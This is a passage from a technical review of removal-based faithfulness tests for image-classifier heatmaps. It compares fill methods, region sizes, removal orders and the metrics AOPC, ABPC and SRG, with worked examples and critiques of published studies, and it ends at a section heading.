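A marginal fill draws $z$ from $p(z)$, independently of the remaining pixels $x_S$. A conditional fill draws it from $p(z \mid x_S)$, the distribution of content that could plausibly appear beside those pixels. If a fill followed $p(z \mid x_S)$ exactly and the classifier's probabilities were exact, the classifier's average output over fills would be the probability of the class given only the remaining pixels. Blücher and colleagues note that marginal fills also have an advantage. They break the link between removed and remaining pixels, which allows a causal reading in which the tester changes one part of the input while holding the rest fixed.

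The two types of fill can give the same heatmap different scores. Suppose a heatmap ranks a bicycle's front wheel highest, and the network does use that wheel. A good conditional fill may draw a wheel back in, because the frame and handlebars make it likely, and the output will hardly change. A marginal fill puts something unrelated there, and the output falls. The test measures how much the wheel adds to the rest of the picture with a conditional fill, and how much the network's output depends on those pixels with a marginal fill. A heatmap that scores pixels by what the network computed from them, as LRP does, describes that dependence, so a conditional fill can give it a poor score by testing it for something it does not measure.

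Classical inpainting needs no training. The version that Blücher and colleagues used, from the OpenCV image library, extends the surrounding pixel values into the hole. It is deterministic and takes little compute. It works well for small holes but leaves a smooth blur in large ones. Noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds noise, works on a similar principle and gives similarly blurry results.

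Diffusion inpainting uses a generative model, which makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Afshar and colleagues and Blücher and colleagues both rely on RePaint, a procedure that works with a diffusion model trained on whole images:

1. Start with pure noise in the whole frame.
2. At each step, take the remaining pixels from the original image, with noise added to match the current step.
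3. Take the removed region from the diffusion model's own slightly cleaner estimate, and join the two parts.
4. Add some noise back and repeat the step several times, so that the new region comes to fit the old pixels in content as well as texture.

The content of a diffusion fill depends on the images used to train the diffusion model. Blücher and colleagues used a model that receives no class label and can generate anything plausible, including the removed object. Afshar and colleagues trained theirs only on healthy lymph-node tissue, so it replaces a tumour with normal cells. This prevents the fill from restoring the evidence and suits a detector that only decides whether a tumour is present. The approach would be hard to apply to a classifier with a thousand classes, because no set of images is neutral for all of them.

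Afshar and colleagues also measured how closely the filled images resembled the originals, using LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual similarity. They report nearly twice the improvement of the best existing fill. This is good evidence that the filled images are realistic, but similarity to the original is an ambiguous goal, because a fill that restored the tumour would score best.

### Leaving a patch out of a transformer

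A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each into a vector, and lets the vectors exchange information through weights called attention. The tester can therefore remove patches without filling them in, using attention masking, which blocks the removed patches so that the rest of the network receives no information from them. A convolutional network has no equivalent, because each of its filters needs a number at every position it covers.

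Attention masking adds no colour, texture or foreign object, but the vectors for the remaining patches usually carry their positions, so the network can still infer the outline of the gap. The tester can remove only whole patches, and a transformer trained on complete images may never have processed an incomplete one.

### The size and shape of the regions

Single pixels are poor units in photographs because each one is nearly the same as its neighbours. Removing one destroys little information, and a conditional fill restores it almost perfectly. Removing many scattered pixels can still lower the model's score a lot. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* attributes part of the decline in pixel-flipping curves to "pixel isolation", the unnatural pattern of isolated pixels, rather than to the loss of the information they carried. Blücher and colleagues used 10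 to 500 regions in their comparison of fills, and up to 5,000 in other experiments. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 25 equal regions would measure about 45 by 45 pixels each, and 5,000 would measure about 3 by 3.

The best region size depends on the fill. Blücher and colleagues found that the data-set mean, the histogram colour and the training patch disturbed the model less when the regions were large, because small regions produced a busier pattern and more missingness bias. Both types of inpainting disturbed the model less when the regions were small, because a small hole is easier to fill convincingly than a large one, even if the total area removed is the same.

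Sokol and Flach found that the mean-colour fill is less effective when segments are small. This does not contradict the result above, because they filled each segment with its own mean rather than the data-set mean. With tiny segments, their method produces a slightly pixelated copy of the picture, which the model still recognises easily, so its output stays high. Filling the same segments with the data-set mean scatters grey specks over the picture, and the output falls partly because of those specks.

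Regions can also follow the content of the image. The SLIC algorithm groups adjacent pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels, with a setting that controls how freely their borders may bend. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whole objects. Such regions match the units people think in, but their outlines carry information. If a tester blacks out a region shaped like a dog, the black silhouette still shows a dog. This is called mask leakage, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* found that it strongly affects the results of removal tests.

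Afshar and colleagues derive the regions from the heatmap by clustering its pixels into five bands of intensity. They fill the bands one at a time, starting with the highest, and leave the lowest untouched. The regions' outlines therefore differ between heatmap methods, so the leakage can differ too.

Summing and averaging the pixel scores in each region rank equal squares in the same order, but they can rank irregular regions differently when the regions vary in size. For example, a region of 1,000 pixels with a mean score of 0.2 has a sum of 200, while a region of 100 pixels with a mean of 1 has a sum of 100. Summing ranks the large region first, and averaging ranks the small one first. Blücher and colleagues averaged the scores. Summing favours large regions, which can make the curve fall faster without the heatmap being any better, because removing a large region destroys more of the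 image in one step.

### Scoring a fill without a heatmap

Blücher and colleagues proposed a way to compare fills before any heatmap enters. They remove regions in random order and record the probability of the class the model originally predicted. They call the area under this curve the R-OMS score, for "reference out-of-model-scope". With $n$ regions, a random order $\pi$ and the image $x^{(s)}$ after $s$ removals,

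$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=0}^{n} f_{\hat{c}}\left(x^{(s)}\right) \right]$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the originally predicted class. This is the random baseline of a removal test that reports the area under the curve. Suppose that, as four regions disappear in random order, the average output under one fill is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and under another it is 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean heights are 0.60 and 0.34. Blücher and colleagues would call the fill with the higher score more reliable, because the model can still use the part of the image that remains.

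Like other removal tests, R-OMS tracks the original class throughout. Tracking the highest probability for any class would work poorly, because that probability can rise again as the test removes more regions and the fill itself starts to resemble another class, such as a duck or a checkerboard.

In the preprint of January 2024, the choice of fill had the largest effect on the score (0.188), followed by the number of regions (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the regions (0.037). For each figure, Blücher and colleagues varied one choice between its extremes with the others fixed, took the largest difference in R-OMS, and reported the interquartile range over all experiments. That is an odd summary, because an interquartile range measures how much the differences vary, not their typical size, although the preprint also describes the figures as average variation. The figure for the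 model rests on only five combinations of the other settings. The gap between the fill and the other choices is wide enough to trust, but the order of the three smaller effects is less certain.

Diffusion inpainting had the highest R-OMS throughout. Using SAM to draw the regions raised the score for the data-set mean, the histogram colour and the training patch, but lowered it for both types of inpainting, which fit object-shaped pieces poorly into their surroundings. Blücher and colleagues concluded that SAM's outlines are generally not worth the extra computation.

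The model's effect is clearest in two versions of ResNet-50. One is the standard version from the torchvision library. The other, from the timm library, was trained with a newer procedure that used elaborate augmentation, meaning that its training images were altered in many ways. When Blücher and colleagues replaced regions with the data-set mean, which leaves grey patches, the standard network's confidence fell quickly, but the timm network kept predicting the correct class even when much of the image was gone. They infer that the timm network had learned to ignore flat, uninformative patches and rely on what remained. The comparison shows that a tester can't judge a fill by eye, though it doesn't isolate which part of the training procedure was responsible.

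A high R-OMS score can mean that the model copes well with missing content, but it can also mean that the fill hasn't removed the content. The model still gave Sokol and Flach's dog 77% with all but one segment filled, so that fill would get an excellent R-OMS score even though it failed to hide the dog. The rise with SAM regions has a similar cause, and Blücher and colleagues relate it to mask leakage. One way to check for leakage is to see whether the model still names the right class at the end of the curve, when every region is gone. If it does, the fill is leaking. A data-set mean passes this check automatically, because every image ends as the same grey rectangle.

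Diffusion inpainting could also score well by painting the removed object back in, but this probably accounts for little of its score on the vision transformer that Blücher and colleagues tested. On that network, diffusion inpainting and simply omitting the patches gave closely matching R-OMS scores and similar internal activations, and omitting a patch can't restore anything. This is harder to check on convolutional networks, because they can't omit patches.

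### What the fill does to a comparison of heatmaps

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, then tested five class-specific heatmap methods, one of them in two variants, on 116 scans. They removed 5% of the patches at a time, most relevant first, and computed the area under the model's confidence curve, where a lower area means a better heatmap. They ran the test with four kinds of removal: a "black" fill of −10, a "white" fill of 10, a fill with each scan's own minimum intensity, and attention masking. The scans were normalised so that zero is the average intensity, and both −10 and 10 are outside the range of the test scans.

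| Removal | Random order | Best method | Worst method | Random minus best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.358 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 | 0.077 |
| Minimum intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.176 |

With the black fill, all the heatmaps score about the same as a random order. The scores are all close to one third, which is what a model with three classes would give on average if it had stopped responding to the scan. Most likely, the first few black patches made the confidence collapse, wherever they were. With attention masking, random removal leaves much of the confidence intact, and two methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout (which weights a transformer's attention by its gradients), clearly beat random removal. A tester who had used only the black fill would have concluded that these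 heatmaps carried no information.

Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation under fixed fills to off-distribution input. This can't be the whole explanation, because white is as far outside the normal range as black, yet it still separated the best methods from random order. The table fits a simpler pattern, in which the gap between random order and the best method widens as the random score rises. If random removal already destroys the output, a good heatmap can do little better.

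Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill, but their results only partly support this. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the top two places under all four kinds of removal, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, came last each time. The top two swapped places, but the differences between their scores were well inside the confidence intervals. GMAR, another attention-based method, scores 0.412 under attention masking in one table and about 0.445 in another, and the second score would put it last. The study is also small, with one model that reached an accuracy of only 0.57. They reply that a heatmap should be faithful to a weak model too, which is right, but a weak model's predictions are uncertain, so its confidence has less room to fall when pixels are removed.

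When the heatmaps being compared are stronger, the choice of fill can determine whether a new method appears to be an advance. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) proposes a heatmap method for VMamba, an image network that reads patches in sequence, and compares it with MambaLRP, the version of LRP for such networks. The comparison uses the gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves (ABPC), measured in logits on 1,000 images. With the data-set mean as the fill, the new method led by 4.16 to 3.88 on the smaller of two networks and by 3.81 to 3.72 on the larger.

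Kakati and Puhan then kept the heatmaps unchanged and switched the fill to a blur with a $\sigma$ of 10 pixels. The 95% interval for their method's lead over MambaLRP was now 0.003 to 0.118 on the smaller network and −0.029 to 0.087 on the larger. They had decided in advance to treat differences within 0.10 as negligible, so they reported their method as no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and equivalent on the larger. The settings of both methods may explain part of the change. Kakati and Puhan chose them on a separate set of images by maximizing the score with the mean-colour fill, and they tried more combinations for their own method than for MambaLRP.

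## Which order to remove in, and why the orders disagree

Removing the highest-scored regions first mainly tests the top of a heatmap's ranking. A tester can also remove the lowest-scored regions first, and if those regions contribute nothing, the output should stay steady. The two orders often favour different heatmap methods, even with the same network, images and fill. For instance, *Evaluating Feature Attribution* reports that the two orders gave inconsistent rankings of Integrated Gradients and two smoothed variants of it.

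### The two orders and the area between them

Least relevant first (LeRF) is the exact reverse of most relevant first (MoRF). Some papers write "influential" for "relevant" and shorten the names to LIF and MIF. A good heatmap produces a MoRF curve that falls early and a LeRF curve that stays high until nearly everything is gone. The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) is the average gap between them:

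$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\right) \right\rangle_{p(x)}$$

In the four-region example, the MoRF curve has a mean height of 0.38 and the LeRF curve 0.62. The difference, 0.24, is the ABPC found earlier by subtracting the two AOPCs. A negative ABPC means that the heatmap would score better with its ranking of regions reversed.

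A random ranking has an average ABPC of zero, because the reverse of a random order is another random order. ABPC therefore has a built-in baseline, whereas AOPC needs a separate random run. For an image network, *MambaLRP* reports ABPC scores, in logits, of −0.001 for random heatmaps, −0.018 for gradient times input (each pixel's gradient multiplied by its value), 1.217 for Integrated Gradients and 4.715 for the paper's own method.

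### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores together with RISE, a heatmap method that averages many random masks, weighting each by the model's output on the masked image. The deletion score is the area under the MoRF curve, so lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the curve produced by starting with everything removed and restoring regions from the highest-scored down, so higher is better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, still call the two scores standard, although they criticise the usual fills.

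With the same fill, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read backwards. Suppose an image has $n$ regions, ranked $r_1$ to $r_n$ from most to least relevant. Restoring the top $k$ regions produces the same image as removing the lowest $n-k$ in a LeRF run, since both show only $r_1$ to $r_k$. In the four-region example, the LeRF outputs are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and the insertion outputs are the same values in reverse, so both have a mean of 0.62. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) notes the same reversal between two areas it computes for text. With one fill, the insertion score minus the deletion score is therefore ABPC.

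This identity holds only if the removal runs to the end and the altered image depends only on which regions are missing. If the tester stops after two of the four regions, the LeRF curve covers 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, while the insertion curve covers 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, so the means are 0.87 and 0.43. An inpainting routine breaks the second condition if it fills each new hole from a picture it has already partly repainted, because the result then depends on the order of removal.

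The fill must also be the same in both runs, but in the standard protocol it differs. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes the RISE protocol, in which deletion replaces pixels with zeros and insertion restores the original pixels to a blurred copy of the image. Subtracting one score from the other then mixes two fills. If the blurred copy alone gives an output of 0.4, every heatmap's insertion curve starts at 0.4 and the scores can differ less.

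The MoRF curve, by contrast, does not determine the insertion curve. After $k$ removals, the MoRF run leaves only the lowest-ranked regions, $r_{k+1}$ to $r_n$, visible. It shares only the intact image and the empty image with the LeRF run. With four regions, there are 16 possible combinations of visible regions, and the two runs together measure eight of them.

The exception is when the regions contribute independently. The output with only the top $k$ regions visible and the output with only the others visible then always add up to the same total, so either curve can be calculated from the other. The four-region example is such a case, since the pairs are 0.6 and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.1 and 0.9. For such additive models, Blücher and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hama and colleagues that both orders have the same best ranking. Image networks are not additive, and for them the two orders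 can disagree.

### What each order tests

Suppose an image has three regions. E1 and E2 hold evidence for the class, like the two wheels of the bicycle, and N is irrelevant background. If either wheel is enough, the output is 0.9 while E1 or E2 is visible and 0.1 otherwise. For a heatmap that ranks the regions E1, E2, N, the MoRF outputs are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, giving an AOPC of 0.4. The insertion outputs are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.70. The table also covers the case where the network needs both wheels, so the output is 0.1 if either is missing.

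| Heatmap's ranking | AOPC, either wheel enough | Insertion, either wheel enough | AOPC, both wheels needed | Insertion, both wheels needed | ABPC, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, E2, N | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| E1, N, E2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| N, E1, E2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

When either wheel is enough for the network, AOPC can't distinguish a heatmap that found only one wheel from a heatmap that ranks the background first. Removing the wheel that the first heatmap found changes nothing, and the output falls only when the second wheel is removed, after the background. Insertion separates the two heatmaps, but it gives the first one full marks even though it missed the second wheel, because one wheel already produces the whole output. When the network needs both wheels, AOPC gives full marks to the heatmap that found only one, and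 insertion can't distinguish that heatmap from the one that ranks the background first.

MoRF tests whether the top-ranked pixels include everything that can support the output, while LeRF and insertion test whether those pixels are enough to support it alone. Researchers who study text models call these properties comprehensiveness and sufficiency. MoRF suits someone who wants to know which pixels to hide to change a decision, and insertion suits someone who wants the smallest set of pixels that supports it.

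Even within one order, there may be no ranking that is best at every step. For one to exist, the best set of $n+1$ regions must always contain the best set of $n$, a condition Møller and colleagues call monotonicity. This condition can easily fail. Suppose region A alone gives an output of 0.5, B and C give 0.1 separately and 0.9 together, and adding only B or only C to A changes nothing. The best single region is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can start with both. The ranking A, B, C has insertion outputs of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the ranking B, C, A has 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Both average 0.50, although the first ranks A highest and the second ranks it lowest.

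### Claims that insertion and deletion are the same

Møller and colleagues write that, with one fill, the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area. The bicycle is a counterexample if "deletion" has its usual meaning. When either wheel alone is enough, the rankings E1, E2, N and E1, N, E2 both have an insertion score of 0.70, but the first has a deletion score of 0.50 and the second has 0.70.

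The formula in the paper explains the difference. At step $i$ it keeps the $d-i$ highest-ranked of the $d$ features, so the *least* relevant features are removed first. The score at each step is one minus the similarity between the model's new output and the original. The resulting curve is one minus the insertion curve, read in reverse, so the identity holds except for an end term of at most $1/d$, which is negligible for an image with thousands of pixels. The text beside the formula describes removal in order of decreasing relevance, so a reader could easily apply the identity to the usual deletion score by mistake. Møller and colleagues train a heatmap method on the insertion area and use the identity to extend their argument to deletion, but the extension holds for the quantity in their formula, not for the MoRF curve.

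*MambaLRP* says that flipping and insertion give "identical results" and therefore reports only flipping. The claim is correct here because the paper compares methods by the LeRF area minus the MoRF area and uses one fill throughout. Restoring the most relevant regions first repeats the LeRF images, and restoring the least relevant first repeats the MoRF images, so the difference is the same. The claim would not hold for either order alone. The printed insertion formula uses the flipping areas with the signs reversed, which is probably a misprint, since it would rank the best method last.

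Blücher and colleagues' preprint contains a similar slip. The equation that defines the MoRF measure is labeled "higher better", while the figure that illustrates it says lower is better. The figure is right, because the preprint defines a method's gain as the random baseline minus its MoRF area, so a smaller area means a better heatmap. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) also treats lower as better for the standard pixel-flipping curve. The slip probably arose because the equation evaluates the model on the leading features of the ranking instead of removing them. As written, it computes an insertion curve, for which higher is better. Anyone who reimplements the test from such a formula should first run it on a heatmap whose quality is obvious.

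### Signed scores, absolute scores and ties

"Least relevant" is ambiguous when a heatmap has negative scores. It can mean the regions with the most evidence against the class or the regions with scores closest to zero. LRP produces both positive and negative scores, but gradient saliency does not because, as Samek and colleagues point out, it uses only the size of the gradient across the colour channels.

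In one linear model, regions P, Q, Z and M contribute 5, 1, 0 and −3 to the logit, so the intact image scores 3, and removing a region sets its contribution to zero. A heatmap with these numbers is correct. Ranking by signed score gives the MoRF order P, Q, Z, M, with outputs 3, −2, −3, −3 and 0 and an AOPC of 4.0. Ranking by absolute score gives P, M, Q, Z. Removing M then takes away evidence against the class, so the output rises from −2 to 1, and the AOPC is 2.6, about a third lower for the same heatmap.

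The LeRF curve also depends on whether the scores are signed or absolute. With signed scores, M goes first and the output rises from 3 to 6 before it falls, while with absolute scores, Z and Q go first and the output barely moves at the start. Bach and colleagues took the second approach with their digits when they flipped the pixels with scores near zero.

Signed ranking suits AOPC, which tests whether a heatmap finds evidence *for* a class. An unsigned method can't rank this way. If it marks M as important, it is right that M affects the output, but its AOPC score suffers. Signed methods therefore have an advantage on images with strong counter-evidence, and a comparison of LRP with saliency should mention this advantage.

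In practice, signed ranking does not always do better. Blücher and colleagues tested gradient times input on an ImageNet network with 25 regions, measuring the gap between the two curves. The gap was 0.05 with signed scores and 0.19 with absolute ones. For Integrated Gradients it hardly changed, from 0.23 to 0.24. Gradient times input probably did worse with signed scores because Blücher and colleagues average the pixel scores in each region, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. A region whose pixels score 4, −4, 3 and −3 averages zero, below a region whose pixels all score 0.5. Taking each pixel's absolute value before averaging raises the first region to 3.5 and reverses the order. So a noisy method may gain from absolute values even though they discard real information.

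Ties cause a different problem. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a large part of its heatmap can have the same score, and the removal order within that part then depends on something other than the heatmap. Suppose a heatmap scores region A in the four-region example at 1 and the other three at 0. After removing A, the code could remove the rest in the order B, C, D, which gives an AOPC of 0.52, or D, C, B, which gives 0.36.

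A tie rule can even give a nonzero ABPC to a heatmap with no information. Suppose a heatmap assigns every region the same value and the code breaks ties in reading order, from A to D. If the code reverses that list for the LeRF run, the ABPC is 0.24, the same as for the informative heatmap. If it sorts again with the same tie rule, both runs go from A to D and the ABPC is 0. Møller and colleagues use a fixed rule, which makes results reproducible but does not solve this problem. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several runs solves it but requires more model runs.

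### Three methods and four answers

Blücher and colleagues illustrate the disagreement by comparing three heatmap methods under two removal orders, filling the removed pixels with either patches from other training images or diffusion inpainting.

| Place | MoRF, training patches | LeRF, training patches | MoRF, diffusion | LeRF, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
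| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |

LRP beats saliency in every column, so the rankings differ only in whether Integrated Gradients comes first or last. Changing either the removal order or the fill switches the ranking, while changing both leaves it the same.

Blücher and colleagues explain the pattern through the random baseline (R-OMS), the area under the curve when regions are removed in random order. If the output is a probability, the area under a MoRF curve can be below this baseline by at most the baseline's own value, and the area under a LeRF curve can be above it by at most the remaining distance to 1. With a baseline of 0.60, the largest possible gap is 0.60 for MoRF and 0.40 for LeRF. With a baseline of 0.34, it is 0.34 for MoRF and 0.66 for LeRF. A fill that lowers the output only slightly therefore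 favours MoRF as a test, and a fill that lowers it sharply favours LeRF.

They checked this by measuring the spread between the methods' curves under each removal strategy. The spread's correlation with the random baseline was 0.88 for MoRF and −0.92 for LeRF, which is strong support.

The bicycle example shows the same mechanism on a small scale. If a network keeps its output after losing one wheel, the random baseline is high, at 0.63, and AOPC distinguishes the best ranking most clearly. If its output collapses after losing one wheel, the baseline is 0.37 and insertion distinguishes the best ranking most clearly. A harsher fill can move a network from the first case towards the second without any change to the heatmap.

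By this explanation, the table's two middle columns are the ones to prefer, because LeRF is the more informative order for training patches, which have a low random baseline, and MoRF is for diffusion inpainting, which has a high one. Those two columns agree on the order LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients. But the two outer columns also agree with each other, which loss of resolution alone would not necessarily produce. Integrated Gradients may have some property that improves its results in those two set-ups. Samek and colleagues connected the fast early fall of its MoRF curve with adversarial examples, small changes to an image that mislead a network.

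### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues then combined the two orders. For each method they compute a gain over the random baseline on each side, and add the gains:

$$\text{MRG} = \text{R-OMS} - A_{\text{MoRF}}, \qquad \text{LRG} = A_{\text{LeRF}} - \text{R-OMS}$$

$$\text{SRG} = \text{MRG} + \text{LRG} = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$$

Here $A$ is the area under the curve for each order. The random baseline cancels, and the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the same quantity as ABPC. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge that Samek and colleagues had discussed a similar measure in an appendix and that later work had not taken it up. They add a reason for using it and a large test of it.

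The test combined five fills, four numbers of regions (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 removal strategies. Each strategy ranked saliency, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LRP and a random heatmap on 100 ImageNet images. Saliency and Integrated Gradients were tested both with and without averaging over noisy copies of the image. The 40 strategies produced 17 different rankings with MoRF and 23 with LeRF. Blücher and colleagues observe that an adversary could promote any method by picking the right set-up. When the random baseline was low, the random heatmap beat established methods in both orders.

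SRG reduced the number of rankings to 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The scores also became steadier. Across the 40 strategies, the variance of LRP's score was 0.0110 for MRG, 0.0128 for LRG and 0.0005 for SRG (standard deviations of about 0.10, 0.11 and 0.02). These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between LRP's MRG and LRG scores, so a change of strategy that raised one usually lowered the other by nearly the same amount.

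The last column of the bicycle table shows why the sum is steadier. AOPC and insertion separate different pairs of rankings depending on whether one wheel is enough, but their combination gives 0.20, 0 and −0.20 in both cases. The drawback is that the ranking E1, N, E2 scores 0, the same as an average random order, even though its top region alone is enough for the decision when either wheel suffices. SRG combines a pass on one test and a failure on the other into a single number, so a report should include both curves as well as the gap.

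SRG still depends on the removal strategy, although Blücher and colleagues claim in the abstract of the published version that it breaks this connection. Subtracting one curve from the other removes the random baseline from the formula, but both curves still come from the model's outputs on filled images. If a fill makes the output collapse at the first removal, whichever region is removed first, the LeRF and MoRF curves coincide and every heatmap scores about zero. Kakati and Puhan's comparison is a milder example. It used the same gap between the curves, and their method's lead still shrank when they changed the fill.

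### Consistent rankings and correct ones

A score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so fewer rankings are good evidence of a better test only if the old tests' sole problem was noise. For example, overlap with the object's outline does not involve filling in removed pixels, so it would produce the same ranking across all 40 strategies without measuring faithfulness.

Blücher and colleagues measure agreement against the ranking that occurs most often, which turned out to be the same for MoRF and LeRF. All 40 set-ups use the same architecture, images and averaging of pixel scores within regions, and all of them alter the image and record the output. A bias that comes with any of these would appear in every set-up and look like consensus. Blücher and colleagues also found that SRG agrees with MoRF when the fill is diffusion inpainting. A tester may therefore not need a diffusion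 model and could use a fill that takes less compute, but this finding only compares one removal test with another.

Architecture is the easiest of these shared features to vary. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues run both removal orders on eight heatmap methods, six architectures and four data sets. A broader benchmark like this can show whether a ranking depends on ResNet-50, but not whether the ranking is right, because nobody knows which regions those networks use. Testing on a model with a planted trigger avoids this problem, since the tester knows in advance which pixels decide the output and can check whether the heatmap that marks them gets the best score.

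## Does a falling output show that evidence was lost?

Testers read a fall in a model's output as lost evidence. The main objection to removal tests is that the model may be responding to the damage itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Images with removed regions are unlike the images the model learned from.
2. On such images the output can fall even if the removed regions held no evidence for the class.
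3. The size of this extra fall depends on the pattern of the removed pixels, for example whether they are scattered or form a block.
4. Different heatmap methods remove different patterns.
5. One method can therefore outscore another because its pattern does more damage, so the scores are not comparable.

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, write the measured fall $F$ as a sum of lost information and damage, which they call perturbation artefacts:

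$$F = F_I + F_A$$

A tester can measure only the total fall, $F$, and not how much of it comes from lost evidence or from damage. Suppose heatmap P has a fall of 0.50, with 0.40 from lost evidence and 0.10 from damage, and heatmap Q has a fall of 0.55, with 0.30 from lost evidence and 0.25 from damage. Q ranks higher, although P's fall includes more lost evidence. If the damage were 0.10 for both, Q's fall would be 0.40 and P would rank higher. Damage that is equal for all methods does not change their ranking, so the objection to comparing methods depends on whether the damage differs between them.

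### Damage without lost evidence

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) computed heatmaps by searching for a small mask that lowers the class score as much as possible. They found that a naive search tended to find masks whose subtle structure pushed the network into nonsensical outputs. Replacing pixels with noise or a constant colour produced such masks more easily than blurring them, because it creates sharp colour contrasts. Such masks therefore exist, but a removal test doesn't search for them and would apply one only if the heatmap happened to produce it.

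Damaging the image can also leave the output too high. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite studies in which a digit classifier could give 91% confidence to an image of random noise. A correct heatmap can therefore get a poor score because the model's confidence can stay high even when the image no longer shows anything.

The most direct evidence of artefacts comes from *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023). Brocki and Chung trained one set of networks on ordinary images and another on a mixture that included images with random pixels and small squares set to zero. They then removed pixels by setting them to zero, so only the second set had been trained on images altered in this way.

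The most informative test removed pixels in order from the lowest signed relevance score to the highest. The logit should rise at first in this order, because the pixels that count against the class are removed first. In ordinary networks it fell immediately and fast. In networks trained on zeroed pixels it rose while the negatively scored pixels were being removed, then fell. Random removal produced no such rise. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Food101, a collection of food photographs. Brocki and Chung hypothesize that, in the ordinary networks, damage from removing pixels hid the benefit of removing counter-evidence.

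On Food101, the area between the perturbation curves for signed Integrated Gradients rose from 11.6 on the ordinary network to 67.7 on the other one. The area for squared SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image and so ignores signs, went from 31.2 to 31.3. Squared SmoothGrad was the best method on the ordinary network but scored far below the signed methods on the other.

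This is strong evidence that familiarity with the fill matters, but it does not measure how much the damage to the images distorted the original scores. The two networks are different models, and the one trained on incomplete images may rely on different pixels. Its accuracy on Food101 was also slightly lower, 81.5% against 83.5%. The signed heatmaps may also have been less faithful to the ordinary network, in which case its immediate fall correctly reflected their quality.

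### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang tested whether the pattern of removal matters. They ran pixel-flipping on the ImageNet validation images with six heatmap methods and a random order, filling removed pixels with either zeros or random noise. Early in the curves, random removal lowered the class score faster than the heatmaps' orders did, but this advantage faded as they removed more pixels. On VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, random order did better than Grad-CAM on both accuracy and class score.

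The heatmap methods also split into two groups. Gradient saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative signals) always outperformed the other three, which included Grad-CAM. Their highest scores are scattered over isolated pixels, as in a random order, while the other three methods mark connected areas.

Wang and Wang then mixed the two patterns. They took the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and removed $n$ of them at random, with $N$ between 15,000 and 30,000 in an image of 50,176 pixels. The removed pixels stayed inside Grad-CAM's region but were scattered within it. On average, the share of them that Grad-CAM would also have put in its own top $n$ is

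$$\frac{n}{N}$$

For $n$ = 9,000 and $N$ = 30,000, the overlap is 30%, so most of the removed pixels ranked lower than the ones Grad-CAM's order would have removed. The output still fell faster than under Grad-CAM's order or a fully random one. The gap with Grad-CAM was widest when $n$ was about half of $N$, and it closed as $n$ approached $N$ and the holes merged into Grad-CAM's solid region.

The experiment shows that the pattern affects the score and that the location does too, since scattering inside Grad-CAM's region worked better than scattering everywhere. It does not show that the pattern's whole effect is damage. Neighbouring pixels carry similar content, so removing every second pixel of a dog's head may destroy more information than removing half of the head in one block, because the fur texture disappears everywhere instead of surviving on one side. Wang and Wang concede that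 they could not change the area, the isolation and the number of removed pixels independently.

Even if some of the pattern's effect comes from lost information, the result undermines the comparison. Suppose two heatmaps mark the same dog's head, one as a smooth patch and the other as dots. The dotted heatmap would score better at first because of its texture, although both heatmaps place the evidence in the same region.

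### Integrated Gradients and the dog that still looks like a dog

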